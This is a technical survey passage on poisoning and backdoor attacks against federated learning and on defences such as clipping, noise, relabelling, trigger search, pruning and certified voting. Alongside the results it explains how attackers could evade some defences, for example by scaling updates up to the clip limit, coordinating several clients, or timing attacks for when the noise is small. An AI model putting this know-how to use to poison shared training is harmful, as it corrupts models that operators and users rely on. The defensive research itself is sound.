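| Coordinate-wise median | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| FLAME | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| GShield | 88.4% | 76.8% |

GShield, Sameera and colleagues' defence, uses the early rounds to learn the normal range of similarity between honest clients' last-layer gradients, and later excludes clients that fall outside it. It would learn the wrong range if attackers were present in those early rounds. The other defences did much better on images. On Fashion-MNIST with 25% malicious clients, the model still recognised 80.5% of the source class with Krum and 85.0% with FLAME. FLAME's success against label flipping in Krauß and Dmitrienko's IID test therefore does not generalise.

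*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) measures how well detectors identify the clients behind a clean-label attack. DeepSight combines the angles between models with information from the output layer, and FreqFed analyses the updates after transforming them into frequencies. Their detection accuracy was:

| Dataset | DeepSight | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 80% |
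| MNIST | 83% | 83% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 91% | 89% |
| STL-10 (photos) | 88% | 85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 83% | 86% |

These detectors did much better than guessing, but their error rates for honest and malicious clients ranged from 5% to 29%. Errors at these rates could let through enough malicious updates to plant a backdoor, or exclude many honest clients over a long training run. FreqFed's average accuracy was about 85% for the clean-label attack and 86% and 84% for two other attacks in the same tests, so correct labels did not make the clean-label attack unusually hard for it to detect.

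All these comparisons assume that malicious clients are a minority that differs from the rest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) notes that defences such as FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME address only deliberately malicious clients. If an outsider's poisoned images reach many honest clients, most updates may be slightly poisoned in the same way, and no client would necessarily stand out. Correct labels also matter more to the outsider than to a malicious client.

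### What each inspector can see

Someone can also test the finished model. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes backdoors as harder to detect than label flipping because the model works normally until the trigger appears. This advantage comes from the trigger, so a dirty-label backdoor has it too. The table compares label flipping with a clean-label backdoor at each point where someone might look for an attack:

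| Inspector | Label flipping | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Person checking a client's labels | Unaltered images with wrong labels | Images with plausible labels, perhaps with a pattern or distortion |
| Program analysing a client's samples | High loss under a trusted classifier | Sometimes high loss, unusual activations or neighbours with other labels; some attacks leave little trace |
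| Server comparing whole updates | Little difference in a large network, though some defences still catch it | Sometimes an unusual length or angle; results vary between defences |
| Server examining the output layer | Large gradients in the source and target rows that oppose honest ones | Small gradients from easy images, larger ones from images perturbed to resemble another class |
| Server comparing clients with each other | Similar updates if several clients flip the same labels | Similar updates if several clients plant the same backdoor |
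| Server that receives only a sum | No individual updates to compare | No individual updates to compare |
| Operator testing the model on clean images | More errors on the source class | Usually normal accuracy |
| Operator who knows the trigger | No trigger to test | Triggered images assigned to the target class |

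## Which defences do not depend on finding wrong labels?

A server can limit or repair the damage from poisoning without knowing which client or sample caused it. It can cap the size of every update, add noise, repair the finished model, or let several separately trained models vote. Clients can also correct suspicious samples before they train. In principle, all these defences also work against clean-label backdoors, but researchers have tested most of them only on attacks that change labels.

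### Limiting the size of updates

Averaging weakens a malicious update, but an attacker can compensate by multiplying it. If 30 equally weighted clients take part in a round, a malicious client that multiplies its update by 30 adds the whole change to the shared model. Clipping prevents this. The server chooses a maximum length $M$ and shortens any update that exceeds it:

$$\Delta_k \to \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\| / M)}$$

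With $M = 3$, the server divides an update of length 12 by four and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens by certain writers as ones, which is a dirty-label backdoor triggered by handwriting style. One malicious client took part in every round. It knew the clipping limit and kept its scaled-up update within that limit.

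In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack, because the attacker multiplied its change by 30 and so could train only a change of length 0.1. This limit had almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 was too high to stop the attack on its own, but adding a little random noise to the shared model weakened the backdoor without much harm to accuracy.

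Clipping is less useful against clients that never enlarge their updates. *FLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several malicious clients with the same target can plant a backdoor together while each sends an update of normal length. A clean-label attacker who only poisons data and trains as prescribed may also send updates of normal length. Clipping and noise did not reduce the clean-label backdoor's success in Krauß and Dmitrienko's test. However, nine of their 20 clients were malicious, compared with one in 30 in Sun and colleagues' test, which may explain much of the difference in results.

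To clip updates, the server must also be able to measure each one's length, which secure aggregation prevents. Sun and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that an update lies within a permitted range, but efficient versions were still a research problem in 2019. Asking clients to clip their own updates does not solve this, because malicious clients may not comply. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that malicious clients do much more damage when they can skip both clipping and adding noise, though it covers attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

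### What noise costs

Random noise can obscure the parameter changes a backdoor depends on, but it also obscures what honest clients have learned. Much of the work on noise-based defences draws on differential privacy, which uses clipping and noise to limit how much one person's data can affect a model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes that applying differential privacy to whole clients bounds each client's influence on the shared model.

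Wei and colleagues compared fixed and dynamic noise. Both have a standard deviation of $\sigma S$, where $\sigma$ is a chosen scale and $S$ is the largest effect that one example should have on the gradient. With fixed noise, $S$ is always the clipping limit. If the limit is 4 and $\sigma = 6$, the standard deviation is 24 throughout training. With dynamic noise, $S$ is the length of the largest gradient in the current batch, up to the limit. When that length falls to 1, the same $\sigma$ gives a standard deviation of 6. Wei and colleagues also reduce $\sigma$ as training proceeds.

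They measured main-task accuracy with enough noise to stop someone reconstructing training images from the gradients:

| Dataset | No noise | Fixed noise | Dynamic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| LFW (faces) | 69.5% | 64.9% | 68.3% |

In a separate test, they measured how well dynamic noise protects the class under attack. The figures are F1 scores, which count both missed examples and false alarms, with 10% malicious clients:

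| Target class | Victim class, no attack or defence | Victim class, attack only | Victim class, attack and noise | Other classes, attack only | Other classes, attack and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 97.0% | 44.9% | 85.3% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Truck | 88.1% | 50.3% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| Cat | 78.4% | 40.3% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 70.7% |

Dynamic noise restored most of the lost performance on the victim class, but lowered scores on the other classes by up to 4.7 points. Wei and colleagues describe label flipping, dirty-label backdoors and clean-label poisoning separately, but do not break the scores down by attack. The scores measure errors on ordinary images, so they are weak evidence about backdoors of either kind. The test did not compare dynamic noise with fixed noise, so it does not support their claim that dynamic noise is much more effective against poisoning.

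Dynamic noise is weakest late in training, when poisoning is most effective. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may then be too weak to cancel the malicious updates. They added a step that removes outlying updates, which raised the victim-class score for trucks from 78.7% to 87.1%. An attacker who knows how the noise declines could wait until it is small, and one who controls many clients could outweigh it.

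Other attacks have required far more noise to stop. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the F3BA backdoor attack, and the noise that neutralised it in most rounds cut main-task accuracy by nearly half. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attack on a text model changed only the parameters for a few rare words. It still succeeded about 75% of the time even when there was enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task. Neither result concerns clean-label samples.

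FLAME also uses clipping and noise, and its results vary widely. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested it against three backdoor attacks, none of them clean-label. FLAME cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 12.2% on Sent140, a collection of tweets, but only to 95.2% on photos of fruit. Without an attack, FLAME lowered accuracy on the tweets from 66.0% to 58.9%.

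### Correcting samples before training

Sagduyu and colleagues designed their relabelling defence for vehicle safety messages that an attacker has altered but left labelled "benign". The vehicles have no central server. Each one averages its model with those of its current neighbours, so nobody can compare all the updates. The defence therefore runs once on each vehicle, before training starts.

It gives each message labelled "benign" a suspicion score, the weighted sum of five measurements:

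| Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|
| How much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one | 1.75 |
| Number of features with values extreme even for malicious messages | 1.25 |
| Number of near-identical benign-labelled messages | 0.75 |
| The model's loss on the message with the label "benign" | 0.5 |
| Share of the 11 nearest neighbours labelled malicious | 0.5 |

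The defence flags messages that score at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average. It relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious, up to a fixed number, and may discard some of the others.

With the defence, attack success stayed low even as the number of compromised vehicles increased, and accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed. Sagduyu and colleagues plot these results but do not state the percentages, so the defence is hard to compare with others.

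They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Several measurements closely match this attack, which writes the same extreme values into every poisoned message. An attacker could use more varied or less extreme values, though this would probably weaken the attack.

The threshold is another weak point. Suppose, for simplicity, that all clean messages have one score and all poisoned messages have a higher one. If a share $\epsilon$ of the messages is poisoned, the poisoned ones lie

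$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}$$

standard deviations above the average. This is 3 for a share of 10%, but only 2 for a share of 20%, which is below the threshold. Real scores vary more, but heavier poisoning could still make each poisoned message look less unusual.

The defence needs both features and labels, so it has to run where the data are, and a malicious client can skip it or poison the data afterwards.

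### When is it worth defending?

Sagduyu and colleagues also model the choice between attacking and defending as a game. Let $r_A$ be the probability that an attack succeeds without the defence and $r_D$ the probability that it succeeds with it. An attack costs $c_A$ and the defence costs $c_D$, in the same units. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
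| **Defend** | $-r_D - c_D,\ \ r_D - c_A$ | $-c_D,\ \ 0$ |
| **Do not defend** | $-r_A,\ \ r_A - c_A$ | $0,\ \ 0$ |

The outcome depends on the two costs and on the benefit of defending, $r_A - r_D$. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice:

- If an attack costs more than $r_A$, nobody attacks and nobody defends.
- If it costs less than $r_A$ and the defence costs more than its benefit, the attacker attacks and the defender does nothing.
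- If it costs less than $r_D$ and the defence costs less than its benefit, the attacker attacks and the defender defends.
- If it costs between $r_D$ and $r_A$ and the defence costs less than its benefit, both sides choose at random.

In the last case, the attacker attacks with probability $c_D/(r_A - r_D)$ and the defender defends with probability $(r_A - c_A)/(r_A - r_D)$. Suppose, for illustration, that the defence cuts attack success from 0.8 to 0.1, an attack costs 0.3 and the defence costs 0.14. The attacker then attacks 20% of the time and the defender defends about 71% of the time. A more effective defence would make attacks rarer.

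The defender's expected loss in this example is 0.16. If the defender could credibly announce that it would always defend, the attacker would no longer gain by attacking, and the defender would lose only the 0.14 from running the defence. The model excludes this possibility because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. It also treats all vehicles as one defender and leaves out any effect on ordinary accuracy. An operator would find the model difficult to apply because it requires expressing the cost of running software and the harm from a missed malicious message in the same units.

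### Looking for a trigger in the finished model

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to inputs that makes a model assign them to that class. If most classes require changing 100 pixels but "bird" requires changing only nine, those nine pixels may be a trigger. An operator could then block inputs that contain it. The search uses the model's responses without using the training labels, so correct labels alone would not hide a backdoor from it.

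*Sniper Backdoor* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on a federated version of Gu and colleagues' dirty-label attack in which the trigger affects only one source class. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly score exceeds 2, and it did not flag the target class in any of the settings tested. It searches for a change that works on every input, which makes a trigger that works for only one source class harder to find. *Sniper Backdoor* also notes that Neural Cleanse cannot reconstruct triggers that vary between inputs.

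According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Neural Cleanse works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of classes. It would therefore not work for a natural trigger such as sunglasses. An attacker who knows that the operator will try to reconstruct the trigger this way can choose a different kind, as Wang, Song and colleagues did in their self-supervised attack. No published work appears to test trigger reconstruction on a clean-label backdoor in ordinary horizontal federated learning.

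### Removing neurons

Pruning can remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. A backdoor may depend on neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so removing those neurons could weaken it without much effect on the main task. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) combines pruning with adjusting extreme weights and having the clients train the pruned model further. The extra training improved main-task performance without undoing the defence.

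Wei and colleagues obtained a worse result when they applied CLP to a model with a federated backdoor. CLP prunes channels (groups of neurons in a convolutional layer) whose output can change unusually strongly when the input changes. Pruning enough channels to lower attack success satisfactorily also drastically reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The model's channels did not differ much in sensitivity or size, so it was hard to tell which ones carried the backdoor. Wei and colleagues conclude that pruning alone may not be enough in federated learning.

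These experiments did not include clean-label backdoors, which could be harder to prune. If a trigger resembles strong features of the target class, as in Narcissus, the backdoor may use the same neurons as ordinary images of that class. An attacker who expects pruning could also train the backdoor into neurons that the main task needs.

### Certificates based on noise

The defences so far do not guarantee protection against a new attack. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to provide a limited guarantee, called a certificate. In each round, the server clips the parameters of the shared model and adds noise. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on the prediction for each test input. The certificate gives a radius for that input. If the attackers changed their training samples by less than this radius, the prediction is the same as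 it would have been without the attack.

If $R$ identical attackers take part, the radius is

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\,C}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the estimated vote shares of the top two classes. $a$ measures each attacker's strength and grows with the attacker's weight in the average, its local training, its share of poisoned samples and the factor by which it multiplies its update. $L$ limits how much a change in a sample can change the gradient. $C$ is at most 1 and shrinks as honest training continues after the attack.

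Doubling the number of attackers therefore halves the radius. A close vote also reduces it. If the top two classes receive 50% and 30% of the votes instead of 70% and 10%, the radius is about 3.5 times smaller. More noise enlarges the radius but lowers accuracy.

Xie and colleagues derived the value of $L$ used in their experiments for samples whose inputs change but whose labels stay the same. This happens to match a clean-label attack, although their threat model also allows changed labels. They tested only logistic regression because the proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks lack. The proof also assumes that all attackers act in a single round.

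Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *FLCert* that even one malicious client can break the guarantee by changing its data as much as it likes or using a different attack. Clean-label poisoning fits the limit on changes better because the attacker wants the images to look almost unaltered. But an attacker who returned round after round would still violate the assumption that the attacker acts in only one round.

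### Certificates based on voting

FLCert assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients, not on the size of their changes. In its deterministic version, the server permanently assigns each client to one group based on its user ID. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every test input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, whatever it does to its data or updates.

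Suppose that the leading class receives $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. Each malicious client can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. With $m$ malicious clients, the prediction is safe if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

With 500 models and 100 malicious clients, a vote of 360 to 140 is safe because the malicious clients could narrow it only to 260 to 240. They could overturn a vote of 340 to 160, making it 240 to 260.

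Cao and colleagues tested this version on MNIST with 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups. Its certified accuracy was 81%, meaning that at least 81% of test images would receive the correct label whatever the malicious clients did. However, each model learns from very little data. With 60,000 training images, the average group has two clients and 120 images. That may be enough to recognise digits, but harder tasks need more data per model. Larger groups would provide it, but there would be fewer models, so each malicious client would control a larger share of the votes.

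A second version draws random groups that can overlap, as the earlier method in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) did. When there are too many possible groups to train a model for each, the server trains models for a sample of groups and estimates the vote shares. The guarantee then has a small probability of being wrong, which the operator can set in advance.

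FLCert's guarantee covers clean-label backdoors, dirty-label backdoors and label flipping without a separate test of each. For a backdoor, the relevant vote is on the triggered image, and malicious clients cannot change its outcome if the winning label's lead is large enough. The outcome can still be wrong, because a trigger can also confuse models that have no backdoor. The 81% refers to ordinary test images, so an operator would need to certify triggered images separately.

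Knowing how FLCert works does not help an attacker who controls too few clients. The attacker would have to control more, for example by registering fake devices before training. An outsider could instead poison data that honest clients collect, and every client that trains on the poisoned images counts as malicious for the guarantee. If the images reach 300 of the 1,000 clients, they could affect up to 300 of the 500 models, and no vote would be certain to withstand that.
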